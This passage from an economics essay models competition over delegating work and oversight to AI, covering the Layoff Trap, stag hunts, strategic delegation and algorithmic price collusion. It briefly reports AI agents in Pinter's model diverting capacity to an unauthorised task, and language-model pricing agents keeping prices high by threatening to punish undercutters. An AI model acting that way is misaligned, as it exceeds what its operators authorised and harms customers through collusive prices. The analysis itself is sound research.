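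Real firms have different tipping points, and a small change in one firm's tipping point can determine whether many others delegate. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, illustrates this idea, which comes from Schelling, with a party where nobody is dancing. One bold guest starts, a few others join because they needed to see only one dancer, and then guests who needed to see a small crowd join too. Similarly, in a market of ten chains, the first might delegate regardless, the second once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten would end up delegating. If the second chain waited for two others instead of one, only the first would delegate. Nine of the ten chains have the same tipping points in both markets, but someone comparing the outcomes might conclude that managers in one market were keen on AI and managers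 in the other were suspicious of it.

Hila applies this to people using AI tools. Users who check an AI system's output may stop once most others have, because checking puts them at a disadvantage. Hila calls this delegation lock-in. The paper treats the choice between careful and careless use as a prisoner's dilemma, and the choice in small groups of whether to disclose AI use as a coordination game. Because it assumes the order of the payoffs in both games, it is evidence that either is possible, but weak evidence of which one users face.

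Trust gets harder to maintain as the number of firms grows. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people hardly could. Suppose that Alder has ten rivals, that each will independently keep human control with a probability of 90 per cent, and that keeping control would be a mistake for Alder if even one rival delegated. The chance that all ten keep control is only about 35 per cent. For that chance to reach two-thirds, Alder would have to be about 96 per cent sure of each rival. Less trust is needed in a market with a tipping point of one third, because keeping control can remain the better choice even if a few firms delegate.

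After firms have delegated, AI agents' beliefs about risk can also be self-fulfilling. Pinter's model economy can have two equilibria, one in which the agents divert little capacity to an unauthorised task and one in which they divert a lot. When a common loss looks likely, the expected return to useful work falls by more than the agents' reward for the unauthorised task, so they divert more capacity, which makes the loss even more likely.

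Mutual delegation is also worse for each firm when the market has more firms. If each delegating firm does harm *h* to every firm in the market, each of *N* firms gets *g* − *r* − *Nh* when all of them delegate. Take the case in which both chains were glad to delegate, with *g* at 8, *r* at 3 and *h* at 1. Two firms get 3 each, five get 0, and six get −1. Alder has the same reason to delegate in each case, because it counts only the harm that its own system does to itself. If the market grew from two chains to six, the delegation that both original chains had welcomed would therefore become a prisoner's dilemma, even if no manager behaved any differently. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find a similar trap in which the harm is the spending that firms lose when laid-off workers have less money.

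## A worked model of the race: automation, lost demand and cancelled gains

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) gives a full model of this trap. The paper is about lost jobs, and nothing in its equations represents human control, but it describes the same kind of race as the one between Alder and Birch. Readers can use its formulas for each part of the race to calculate how far competition pushes firms beyond what they would choose together, and to find the assumptions that the answer depends on.

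### How far seven firms go

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm's work is divided into tasks, and the firm chooses what share of them, α, to give to AI. In the paper's illustrative example, there are seven firms, a worker costs 1 per task and an AI system costs 0.30, so a firm saves *s* = 0.70 on every task it automates. The firm also has to fit AI into its business, which gets harder as it automates more. Once it has automated a share α, fitting AI to the next task costs *k*α, where *k* is the friction, set to 1 in the example.

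The workers are also the industry's customers. In the example, a worker who loses a task recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay, from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs workers 0.70 in income and the industry 0.35 in sales, which is ℓ, the demand loss per task.

The seven firms share customers' spending equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only a seventh of the 0.35, or 0.05. Its six rivals lose the other 0.30 between them, and the firm has no reason to take that into account. Compared with a world without automation, and per unit of work, firm *i*'s profit changes by

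*s*α_i − (*k*/2)α_i² − (ℓ/N)(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_N).

The first term is what the firm saves, the second is the total cost of fitting AI into the business, and the third is its share of the sales that all the firms' automation destroys. One more automated task changes the firm's profit by *s* − *k*α_i − ℓ/N. It keeps automating until this reaches zero, which happens at

α = (*s* − ℓ/N)/*k*.

In the example this is 0.70 − 0.05, so every firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks. A single owner of all seven firms would count all of ℓ on each task and automate only (*s* − ℓ)/*k*, or 35 per cent. The gap between the equilibrium and this joint optimum is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/*k*, or 30 percentage points.

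| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Joint optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 0 points |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 points |
| 7 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Very many | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

Two firms are enough to produce half of the largest possible gap, so the problem can arise in a market that isn't very fragmented.

Firms and workers both lose from the extra automation. As the common rate rises from 35 to 65 per cent, each firm's gain per unit of work shrinks from about 0.061 to 0.016, and workers' income falls by 28 per cent. At these values, the firms would still rather all automate 65 per cent of their tasks than automate nothing, because each still makes a small gain.

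Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads the paper as a restatement of Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry forces each firm to do things that make sense for it but undermine the system all firms need. That fits the last 30 points of automation, but even a monopolist would automate the first 35 because AI is cheap.

### Two versions of the prisoner's dilemma

The formula for a firm's best automation rate does not include its rivals' rates. Automating 65 per cent of its tasks is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whether its rivals automate everything or nothing. This is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the problem an externality rather than a coordination failure such as a stag hunt. Even if the seven managers agreed on 35 per cent and believed each other's promises, each would still do better by automating 65 per cent.

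The profit formula gives the payoffs for a firm that chooses between these two rates:

| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| The firm automates 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

The second row is better in both columns, yet all seven firms would prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one. So the choice between moderate and heavy automation is a prisoner's dilemma.

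The paper presents a starker version without friction, in which firms choose between no automation and full automation. If *k* is 0, a firm that gains from automating one task gains from automating them all, and this happens whenever *s* is greater than ℓ/N. Full automation leaves the firms worse off than if none had automated only if *s* is also less than ℓ. The illustrative values don't meet that condition, because *s* is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. With these values, firms that automated everything would each gain 0.35 per task, though their former workers might be worse off.

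The starker dilemma holds if AI is expensive. Suppose there are two firms and AI costs 0.70 per task, so that *s* is 0.30. When either firm automates, each bears half of the resulting demand loss, or 0.175. A firm that automates alone gains 0.30 − 0.175 = 0.125, while its rival loses 0.175. If both automate, each loses 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05.

With seven firms and ℓ still at 0.35, this dilemma exists only if AI costs between 65 and 95 per cent of the wage. Above that range no firm automates, and below it every owner is better off when all firms automate. The all-or-nothing dilemma therefore mostly concerns AI that is only slightly cheaper than a person. A larger demand loss would extend the dilemma to a much wider range of AI costs. If displaced workers recovered none of their lost income and had been spending all their pay on the industry's products, ℓ would be 1, and the dilemma would remain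 however cheap AI became.

### When some firms hold back together

If four of the seven firms agree to choose the automation rate that maximises their combined profit, they count four-sevenths of the demand loss on each task instead of one-seventh. A coalition of M firms automates at a rate of (*s* − Mℓ/N)/*k*, which here is 50 per cent. The three outsiders stay at 65 per cent, so the market average falls only to about 56 per cent.

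The agreement raises its members' gain from 0.016 to 0.028 per unit of work. But the outsiders' gain rises to 0.046, because they benefit from the spending that the members preserve and give up no savings themselves. If one member left, and the other three responded by raising their rate to 55 per cent, the leaver would still get 0.031, more than it got as a member. An agreement among all seven would reach the joint optimum and give each firm 0.061, but a firm that left it would get 0.091.

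Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also describe practical obstacles to an agreement between firms. A firm can't easily check how much of a rival's work AI is doing, and automation is expensive to undo, so retaliating against a firm that cheats doesn't reverse the damage. They conclude that no voluntary agreement would hold. However, their basic model has only one period, so it leaves out most of what makes retaliation work when firms compete year after year, and they argue the point about irreversibility in words without modelling it.

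### Better AI and the same market shares

In the model so far, an AI system does the same work as a person at a lower cost. The paper's Red Queen result comes from assuming that the AI system also produces more. An automated task now produces φ units of output, where φ is more than 1, and a task done by a person produces 1. A firm that automates more than its rivals therefore produces more than they do. Revenue in the model follows output, so that firm takes a larger share of the industry's sales.

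If each firm has one unit of work and customers spend D in total, this market-share gain adds

D(φ − 1)(N − 1) / (N²[1 + (φ − 1)α])

to the benefit of automating one more task. The expression is zero if AI produces no more than a person (φ = 1), or if there are no rivals to take sales from (N = 1).

Suppose, as in the paper's illustration, that AI produces 10 per cent more than a person and that customers from outside the industry spend 10 on its products. Each firm then automates about 78 per cent of its tasks instead of 65. All seven firms expand by the same amount, so each still has a seventh of the sales. The extra output doesn't raise the industry's total revenue, because customers' spending depends on their incomes, which haven't risen as a result. Instead, the price falls in proportion. The joint optimum therefore stays at 35 per cent, and the gap between it and the level firms choose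 widens from 30 percentage points to 43.

Cheaper AI does not change the gap between the equilibrium and the joint optimum, whereas more productive AI widens it. If AI became cheaper by 0.10 per task, each firm would keep that saving whatever its rivals did, and the equilibrium and the joint optimum would both rise by 10 points.

This fairly small improvement in AI also turns the firms' gain from the race into a loss. At 65 per cent, each firm's profit was 0.016 higher than if nobody had automated. At 78 per cent it is 0.032 lower, so the owners would rather the race had never begun. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest detecting the trap by looking for profits that fall while firms lay off large numbers of workers, but this test would miss their own basic example, in which the firms over-automate by 30 points and profits rise.

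### A tax that works until AI improves

Each firm already bears ℓ/N of the demand loss from automating a task, so a tax equal to the rest, ℓ(1 − 1/N), makes it account for the whole loss without requiring the firms to trust one another. In the example, the tax is 0.30 per automated task, which cuts the firm's saving to 0.40. Subtracting the firm's own 0.05 of lost sales leaves 0.35, so it stops automating at 35 per cent. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others.

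Whether the owners would welcome the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. If the government returned it to the firms in equal lump sums, each firm would keep the full gain of 0.061. If it spent the revenue on something else, each firm would pay 0.105 per unit of work and end up 0.044 below its profit without automation, which is worse than the untaxed race. The paper is right that correcting the problem can benefit both owners and workers, but the owners benefit only if they get the rebate.

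The paper finds that other policies do less to reduce automation. A universal basic income raises everyone's spending, but it doesn't change what a firm gains from automating one more task. A tax on profits takes the same fraction however much a firm automates, so the most profitable level of automation doesn't change. Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation slightly, because some of the money returns as spending. In the example, firms would automate 64 per cent of their tasks instead of 65 if they gave workers half their profits, and 61 per cent if they gave them all.

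The tax is too low once AI produces more than a person, because it charges firms for the lost demand but not for the market share they are trying to take. If AI is 10 per cent more productive than a person, a tax of 0.30 would leave firms automating 49 per cent of their tasks, and reducing that to 35 per cent would take a tax of about 0.45. A government would therefore need to know how much market share firms expect to win from one another, and to revise the tax as AI improved. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a country imposing the tax alone might drive automation abroad.

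### How large is the demand loss?

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, which is too high for Alder's staff. If they spent 2 per cent of their wages at hardware shops, ℓ would be 0.014 and the gap in the basic model would shrink to about one percentage point.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is fair, but the model then has to include firms in those other industries. Most of the harm from Alder's layoffs would then fall on restaurants and garages, and an agreement among hardware chains would do almost nothing about it.

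The Red Queen effect doesn't depend on where workers shop. With AI that is 10 per cent more productive and ℓ at 0.014, the gap is about 13 points, and nearly all of it comes from the contest for market share. For one industry taken by itself, the model therefore produces a real race, but the firms lose little by it, keeping about 97 per cent of the profit gain available at the joint optimum.

The other uncertain part of ℓ is what displaced workers earn next. If they moved to jobs that paid 20 per cent more than their old ones, ℓ would be −0.10. Each firm's automation would then bring customers to its rivals, and firms would automate only 71 per cent of their tasks, below the joint optimum of 80 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this case but think it unlikely, since workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

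Recent evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites figures showing that by June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The OECD, however, judged that language models had so far played a limited part in young people's difficulties in the job market. None of these figures measures how much income and spending disappears for each task that AI takes over, which is the number the model needs.

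Automation could plausibly reduce demand, but models of the whole economy give a wide range of answers about how much. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds modest effects if firms adopt AI gradually and the feedback from lost income is weak. In its stress test of rapid adoption, with no response from government, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) has one scenario in which automation lowers the income and consumption of less skilled workers and another, led by productivity, in which consumption and output rise. It also finds that concentrated share ownership limits how much of the profit from AI comes back as spending.

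#### What happens to the lower prices

The paper adds up firms' profits and workers' incomes, and calls the loss from extra automation a deadweight loss, meaning that it is wasted rather than transferred to somebody else. This sum leaves out consumers. In the basic model, an automated task produces exactly as much as before, so the industry makes the same quantity of goods however many people it lays off. When customers spend less on the same goods, the price has to fall, and customers keep the money that firms lose through the lower price.

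With outside spending at 10 and one unit of work per firm, the price is about 6 per cent lower at 65 per cent automation than at 35 per cent. A pensioner who buys the product benefits from the lower price, but a laid-off worker loses far more in pay than they save on the product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI raises output, and they do not claim that more productive AI lowers welfare overall. The same caution should apply to their basic model, which shows that firms and their workers, taken together, would be better off with less automation, but not whether everyone together would be.

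### The same lost spending as a stag hunt

A different model also starts from lost wages and has two equilibria. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study a local economy of service firms such as law offices and design studios. Each firm can keep a full human team that uses AI, or replace part of the team with AI. People earn the firm more from each additional customer because they can tailor and check the work. But the firm has to pay them even when business is slow, while it pays for AI only as orders arrive.

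If most firms keep their teams, local wages support enough business for the teams to pay for themselves. If most automate, the market becomes too small to cover a team's payroll, and the remaining firms automate to survive. This makes the game a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which firms keep their teams and another in which they automate. Layoffs lower wages, which makes teams cheaper to keep but also reduces spending further. Banerjee and Wang give a condition under which the second effect is stronger and both equilibria remain.

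The two models give different results because of one assumption. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, replacing a person saves 0.70 whether the market is booming or shrinking, while in *The Reverse Big Push* the advantage of having people grows with the number of customers. One could look for evidence by checking whether firms that sell a more personal service lose more of their advantage in a slump than cheaper, automated competitors do.

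Banerjee and Wang illustrate their model with revenue and payroll figures for American professional services, along with rougher assumptions about profit margins and local spending. In their central case, firms keep their teams if AI would replace less than about 36 per cent of a team and automate if it would replace more than about 39 per cent, regardless of what other firms do. They face a stag hunt only between those figures. At 37.5 per cent, for example, a firm does better to keep its team if at least 52 per cent of the others keep theirs.

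That band is narrow, at under one point wide in the most pessimistic case for the feedback and about eight points wide in the most generous one. It narrows further when wages adjust, and would also narrow if displaced workers quickly found other local jobs. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they suggest that a stag hunt based on lost spending alone would need rather particular conditions.

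This difference affects how long government support must last. In the Layoff Trap, the tax has to stay for as long as the demand loss does, because firms would return to 65 per cent the moment it ended. In a stag hunt, temporary support can be enough. A tax on automation or a subsidy for human teams can carry the market past its tipping point, after which firms keep their teams because others do. Banerjee and Wang add that a tax that only charges for the harm may be too small to start this shift, since the first firm to rebuild its team would still lose money. The government may therefore need to add a temporary extra incentive. It may also have to keep the support in place for some time after the tipping point, because firms that expect others to go back to automation may do so themselves, even while most of the market still employs people.

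### From lost jobs to lost control

In these models, Alder's pricing counts as fully automated if AI prepares the prices, even if a manager approves each one. Conversely, people could lose control of the firm without any change in spending or the automation rate. This would happen if software like the management assistants in Critch's story started directing Alder's staff and nobody lost a job.

A model of lost oversight therefore needs a different choice. Suppose that firms use AI in any case, and let δ be the share of decisions that a firm lets it make without approval. As in the two-shop model, *g* is the efficiency gain and *r* the risk cost, now counted per decision. Let *m* be the market-share gain from delegating more than the average firm does, and let H be the harm from each delegated decision that spreads evenly over all N firms, such as damage to the industry's reputation. With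 the same kind of friction as before, firm *i*'s profit changes by

(*g* − *r*)δ_i − (*k*/2)δ_i² + *m*(δ_i − average δ) − H(average δ).

Each firm then delegates [*g* − *r* + *m*(1 − 1/N) − H/N]/*k* of its decisions. Together, they would choose (*g* − *r* − H)/*k*. The gap is

(*m* + H)(1 − 1/N)/*k*.

The firm's own loss of control, *r*, has dropped out. It makes delegation less attractive, but a firm that can no longer understand its own prices bears that harm itself, so it has reason to allow for it with or without rivals. Competition pushes delegation too far only if delegating wins customers from other firms, or if one firm's loss of control harms the others. Suppose there are seven firms, with *k* at 1, *g* at 0.30, *r* at 0.10, *m* at 0.35 and no shared harm. Each delegates 50 per cent of its decisions, although together they would choose 20 per cent, and each ends up worse off than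 if all seven had kept human approval for every decision. If *m* were 0, they would stop at 20 per cent without any agreement.

Firms may also get *r* wrong, because much of the loss arrives late. Catrinescu models a firm whose junior staff can become experts only by practising on work that AI doesn't do. In the baseline, the firm loses no output until 2032, then loses 1.5 per cent of its work by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. Its capacity to do the work that AI can't cover shrinks much faster, by 41 to 79 per cent between 2035 and 2050. These dates come from a simulation in which how fast AI absorbs experts' knowledge is largely a guess. Still, a manager who looks three years ahead, like the one in the model, could easily put *r* at zero.

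In the seven-firm example, that mistake raises delegation from 50 to 60 per cent. The same mistake would raise a monopolist's delegation from 20 to 30 per cent. This part of the problem comes from poor foresight, and an agreement between rivals would not fix it.

In this version, a firm's best δ never depends on what its rivals do, so the model can produce a prisoner's dilemma but not a stag hunt. A stag hunt would require *m* to grow as more firms delegate, as it might if suppliers stopped dealing with people. The model also covers only one period, so it cannot represent lock-in. That would take at least a second period, in which a firm wants its decisions back but the people who used to make them have left.

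A tax on automated tasks would also suit this problem poorly, because Alder would pay as much on a price that a manager had carefully approved as on one that nobody had seen. The equivalent tax here is (*m* + H)(1 − 1/N) on each decision made without approval, or 0.30 in the example. To collect it, an inspector would have to tell a manager who really reviews prices from one who clicks "approve" every 14 seconds.

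## When handing over pricing or output makes competition harsher or softer

In the models so far, firms delegated because an AI system was faster or cheaper than people, or won customers by serving them better. A firm can also profit by giving a decision to an agent with different goals from its own in order to change what its rivals do. Economists call this strategic delegation. The theory began with hired managers, long before pricing software. In this theory, delegation makes competition harsher or softer depending on whether firms choose how much to sell or what price to charge.

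### Managers who order too much

*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) traces the term "strategic delegation" to Schelling, and the first models of it in markets to Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987). In these models, owners decide how to pay their managers, who then run the business.

Suppose two chains, Alder and Birch, sell Christmas trees. Each orders its trees in November, and in December the price falls until every tree has sold. If the chains order Q thousand trees between them, each tree sells for £(10 − Q) more than it cost. When Birch orders q thousand trees, Alder's most profitable order is (10 − q)/2 thousand, and the same formula gives Birch's best order in response to Alder's. When each orders 3,333 trees, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. The margin is then £3.33 a tree, and each chain earns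 about £11,100.

Alder would like Birch to order fewer trees, and Birch would do so if it expected a large order from Alder. But Birch wouldn't believe Alder if it simply announced an order of 5,000, because Birch can work out that if it ordered 2,500 in response, Alder's best order would be 3,750. So Alder hires a manager and pays a bonus on every tree sold, which makes the manager act as if each tree earned £2.50 more than it does. Alder lowers the manager's basic salary to match, so the bonus costs nothing overall. With this contract, the manager will order 5,000 trees. Birch sees the contract and orders 2,500. The margin falls to £2.50 per tree, but Alder earns £12,500 and Birch only £6,250.

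Birch can hire such a manager too. If both chains do, each owner's best choice is a bonus that makes a tree seem worth £2 more than it is. Each manager orders 4,000 trees, the margin is £2, and each chain earns £8,000. A chain earns more by hiring the aggressive manager whatever the other does. It earns £12,500 instead of £11,100 if the other chain hasn't hired one, and £8,000 instead of £6,250 if it has. Yet both chains would earn more if neither hired one, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

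The manager in this example is no better at the job than the owner. Alder gains only because it has made itself unable to back down. If Alder's owner could cut the order after Birch had placed its own, Birch would have no reason to give way. This gives firms a motive for giving up human oversight that was absent from the earlier models. They want to lose the power to override, which is usually a drawback of delegation.

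Tree buyers benefit from the chains' dilemma. They buy 8,000 trees instead of 6,667 and pay £1.33 less for each. This gain is worth about £9,800 to them, while the chains together lose £6,200.

### Managers who charge too much

The result reverses when firms set prices for goods that are similar but not identical. Suppose each chain sells its own brand of paint. If a chain charges £p above cost and its rival charges £p′ above cost, the chain sells 12 − p + 0.8p′ thousand tins a month. When both owners set their own prices, each charges £10 above cost, sells 10,000 tins a month and earns £100,000.

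Alder now wants a manager who is reluctant to sell, so it writes a contract that penalises volume. The manager acts as if each tin cost about £4 more than it does, and raises Alder's margin to £12.35. A price rise is then less risky for Birch, which raises its own margin to £10.94. Alder earns £103,800. Birch does even better, earning £119,700, because it picks up some of the customers Alder's high prices drive away.

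If both chains hire reluctant managers, margins rise to £13.64 and each chain earns £126,400. Delegating is again the better choice for each owner whatever the rival does, but this time both owners earn more than they would if neither had delegated. Customers pay £3.64 more per tin and buy about 7 per cent fewer.

The two examples differ in how a rival reacts. If a chain expects its rival to order more trees, it orders fewer, so the rival's owners gain by looking aggressive. With paint, a chain that expects its rival to charge more also charges more, so the rival's owners gain by looking soft.

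### A contract that nobody sees

Strategic delegation works only if the rival knows about it. Huck and his co-authors cite Katz's 1991 argument that a contract the rival can't observe has no value as a commitment. If Birch doesn't know about the bonus, it still orders 3,333 trees. Alder's manager then brings in 5,000, the margin drops to £1.67, and Alder earns £8,300 instead of £11,100.

A firm can rarely read the code of a rival's pricing system, but it can watch the prices and test how the system reacts. That may be easier than learning how the rival pays its managers. But the rival can change a software setting overnight, and a commitment that is so easy to drop won't influence other firms for long.

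Even when people could see the contracts, the theory's prediction failed in the laboratory. Huck and colleagues had 72 students play owners and managers in the quantity-setting game, with demand six times as large as in the tree example. In each of 15 rounds, two owners each chose either a contract that rewarded profit alone or one that added a sales bonus. Both managers saw the contracts and then chose how much to produce. The theory predicts that owners will always choose the bonus, but they chose it in 17.8 per cent of cases when the same firms met throughout, and in 16.1 and 26.7 per cent in two versions that reshuffled the pairs each round.

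The owners were right to avoid the bonus. Against an aggressive rival, a manager on the plain contract should have cut output from 20 units to 16. Instead, these managers produced between 20.6 and 23 on average, hurting their own firm to deny the aggressive one its gain. When the same firms met throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus earned 293 points, compared with 416 for each owner when neither offered it. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked ending up with less than the other side. Pricing software that only maximises profit would give way to an aggressive rival, so the theory may fit software better than it fitted these students. But if Alder delegates and Birch doesn't, the people at Birch may still refuse to back down.

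### Choosing a slow algorithm

Software settings, such as how fast an algorithm learns, can serve the same purpose as a manager's contract. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) study two firms whose pricing algorithms start out charging mostly high prices and gradually shift towards whichever price earns more. Charging the low price is a dominant strategy, so both algorithms always end up doing so. The owners choose only how fast their algorithms learn, and they care about profits along the way.

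An owner can sometimes earn more with a slower-learning algorithm than with the fastest one available. In one numerical example, both firms earn 8 at high prices and −1 at low prices, while a firm that undercuts earns 9 and leaves its rival with −3. Undercutting a high-priced rival gains a firm 1 and matching a low-priced one saves it 2, so fear is stronger than greed, in the terms used for the two-shop model. If Alder's algorithm moves towards the low price sooner, Birch gains more from lowering its own price, and its algorithm speeds up. Alder then has less time to undercut a high-priced rival. If Birch's learning rate is 1, Alder does best with a rate of about 0.91.

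Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in some markets where fear outweighs greed, both firms settle on moderate speeds, and buyers pay high prices for longer. Where greed is at least as strong as fear, faster is always better, so firms speed up until they reach the limits of the technology. The common assumption that the quicker system wins therefore fails in some markets, even when the algorithms are too simple to threaten or reward one another.

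### People with a colluding algorithm to hand

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people choose whether to use pricing software, whereas much research assumes that every firm uses it. They paired 300 participants as rival sellers. Sixty computerised customers bought from the cheaper seller and would pay up to 4. Sellers chose whole-number prices, and after each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another. Each participant played five such games against changing opponents.

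A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand a whole game over to an algorithm but could not then intervene. The rest could have the algorithm suggest a price each round and then charge whatever they liked. The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms. It charged 4 as long as its rival did, and dropped to 1 if the rival undercut it. Once both sellers had charged 1, it returned to 4. Participants had practised against it and knew that it aimed at long-run profit.

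For those who could hand over the game, average profits per round looked like this:

| | Rival delegates | Rival sets prices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delegates | 120.0 | 57.5 |
| Seller sets prices by hand | 95.2 | 50.3 |

Delegating was the better move in both columns, and 120 each was the most that two sellers could earn, so the sellers faced no dilemma. Their gain came at the customers' expense. Yet on average only about half of the sellers delegated, and the share fell as they gained experience. When sellers could overrule the algorithm, about four-fifths used it.

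Some sellers who kept control earned more than the delegators they faced. They charged 3 when the algorithm charged 4, took all the customers, then charged 1 alongside it until it returned to 4, and started again. This pattern appeared in 44 of the 127 games between a person and the algorithm. A seller who follows it earns an average of 105 per round and leaves the delegator with 15, but would have earned 120 by always charging 4. Normann and colleagues conclude that these people gave up money to come out ahead of their rivals. Delegators who met them had good reason to hesitate before delegating again.

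By the fifth game, the average market price was 3.12 among sellers who had no algorithm, 2.72 among those who could delegate fully to one, and 2.22 among those who could overrule it. Sellers in these groups earned about 94, 82 and 67 each per round, respectively. They would have earned more if nobody had offered them the software, though they would have earned the most if everyone had used it. It is hard to say whether real pricing managers are as keen to outdo one another as these participants, but a firm that rewards its managers for beating a rival gives them the same motive.

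The sellers who could overrule the algorithm faced something close to a stag hunt. Each earned 70.0 if neither used it, 68.7 if both did, and about 61 if only one did. The 70.0 is a rough figure because few pairs went without the algorithm. A person set every price in this version, so using the algorithm and not using it both count as Keep. The sellers were choosing whether to take the software's advice, so these results provide little evidence about giving up control.

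### When one shop keeps a person in charge

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) works out how much difference one human seller can make. In its model, N sellers repeatedly offer the same product, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. AI agents keep prices high by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts. Then one seller goes back to pricing by hand. This person uses a simple strategy that, in the long run, earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have.

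If that seller was earning no more than the typical seller, the average price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N, where N is the number of sellers. This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, so high prices can largely survive, but it drops to 0.33 with ten and 0.14 with 31. When several sellers price by hand, the limit is M/e^(M−1), where M is the number who do so. With five, it is 0.09 however many AI agents remain. High prices can also survive in a market of any size if the AI agents can tell who has gone back to manual pricing and adjust to it.

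Human control of pricing at one chain could therefore greatly benefit the customers of all the others, but the chain that prices manually gets no reward for this. The model starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium, so a seller that takes pricing back must have a reason other than profit, such as distrust of the software.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations and predates pricing by language models. In local markets with two stations, Assad and co-authors (2024) found that profit margins were significantly higher when both used pricing algorithms. When only one did, margins were similar to those under human pricing. This is close to what one would expect from Collina's model. It is hard to reconcile with a race in which firms that adopt late suffer, because a station that kept human pricing does not seem to have lost margin to a rival with software.

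In tests with language models, high prices also depended on the sellers being alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, set prices against each other over many rounds. Two agents told to pursue long-run profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data on past prices. When a language model competed with an older type of learning algorithm, prices were 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. The markup also varied with the number of sellers, rising to 36 per cent with three agents, then falling to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

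### Sharing a supplier

Chains that buy from the same software supplier will be more alike than most. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that use algorithms to guess which customers will pay full price and which need a discount. The guesses are sometimes wrong, and firms that use the same algorithm make the same mistakes.

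Suppose two shops sell a drill that earns £20 at full price and £10 at a discount. Three-quarters of shoppers would pay full price, and the rest are bargain hunters who buy only at a discount. Each shop uses an algorithm to guess which kind of shopper it faces, and the guess is right 80 per cent of the time. If only one shop offers a discount to a shopper who would pay full price, there is a one in five chance that the shopper buys from the more expensive shop anyway. With independent algorithms, both shops wrongly refuse a discount to 4 per cent of the bargain hunters, who go without a drill. With a shared algorithm, that rises to 20 per cent. The share of the other shoppers who pay full price rises from 70 to 80 per cent, and each shop's profit rises by about 2 per cent.

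In this example, the shops would still prefer the shared algorithm if it were right only 77 per cent of the time. Jo and colleagues prove that firms will sometimes choose a less accurate algorithm because it matches their rival's. They also prove that buyers always lose when the algorithms' errors become more alike, as long as both firms follow their algorithms. Firms gain only if enough shoppers compare prices. If most shoppers take the first offer they see, a shop loses few sales to a rival's discount, and shops earn more when their algorithms guess independently.

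This gives Alder a reason to delegate, which is stronger if Birch delegates to the same supplier. As in a stag hunt, each firm wants to match the other, but the firms now like it best when both have handed over pricing.

### Who writes the rules

Many online sellers use simpler software that applies rules written by a person, such as "match the cheapest rival". In 2017 the European Commission reported that most online firms tracked competitors' prices, and that two-thirds of those used software to track them or to set their own prices. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested whether the design of such tools affects prices. Their data cover 966 people in pairs. Each person wrote a pricing rule on a dashboard and could not step in while it ran for 50 periods. The cheaper seller made the sale, and prices could range from 2, the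 competitive price, to 10.

When people wrote their rules without help, the average market price was 3.4. A short message warning against price wars raised it to 4.1. The average reached 5.3 when the dashboard also offered a ready-made, one-click rule. This rule had a starting price of 10 and came with the advice that both sellers would profit from using it. It was a form of tit-for-tat, which responds in kind to the rival. Tit-for-tat rules made up 40 per cent of the rules in that group, compared with 8 per cent among people without help. General advice from a chatbot made no significant difference.

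Some of these increases arose because sellers who had read the same message coordinated with each other. To remove that effect, Hillenbrand and colleagues replayed rules from the first game against the rules of people who had seen no message. Prices were still higher by 0.3 to 0.6. A supplier can therefore raise prices across a market even if only some sellers use its tool, and a supplier that takes a commission on sales has an incentive to do so.

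This experiment undermines the idea that people in charge of prices will protect buyers, because people wrote every rule and the supplier influenced prices through them. Yet people also limited prices to some extent. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models write the rules, pairs of models with their reasoning modes switched on reached an average price of 5.2 without being nudged, about as high as people with the one-click rule. An older model without a reasoning mode priced lower than people did.

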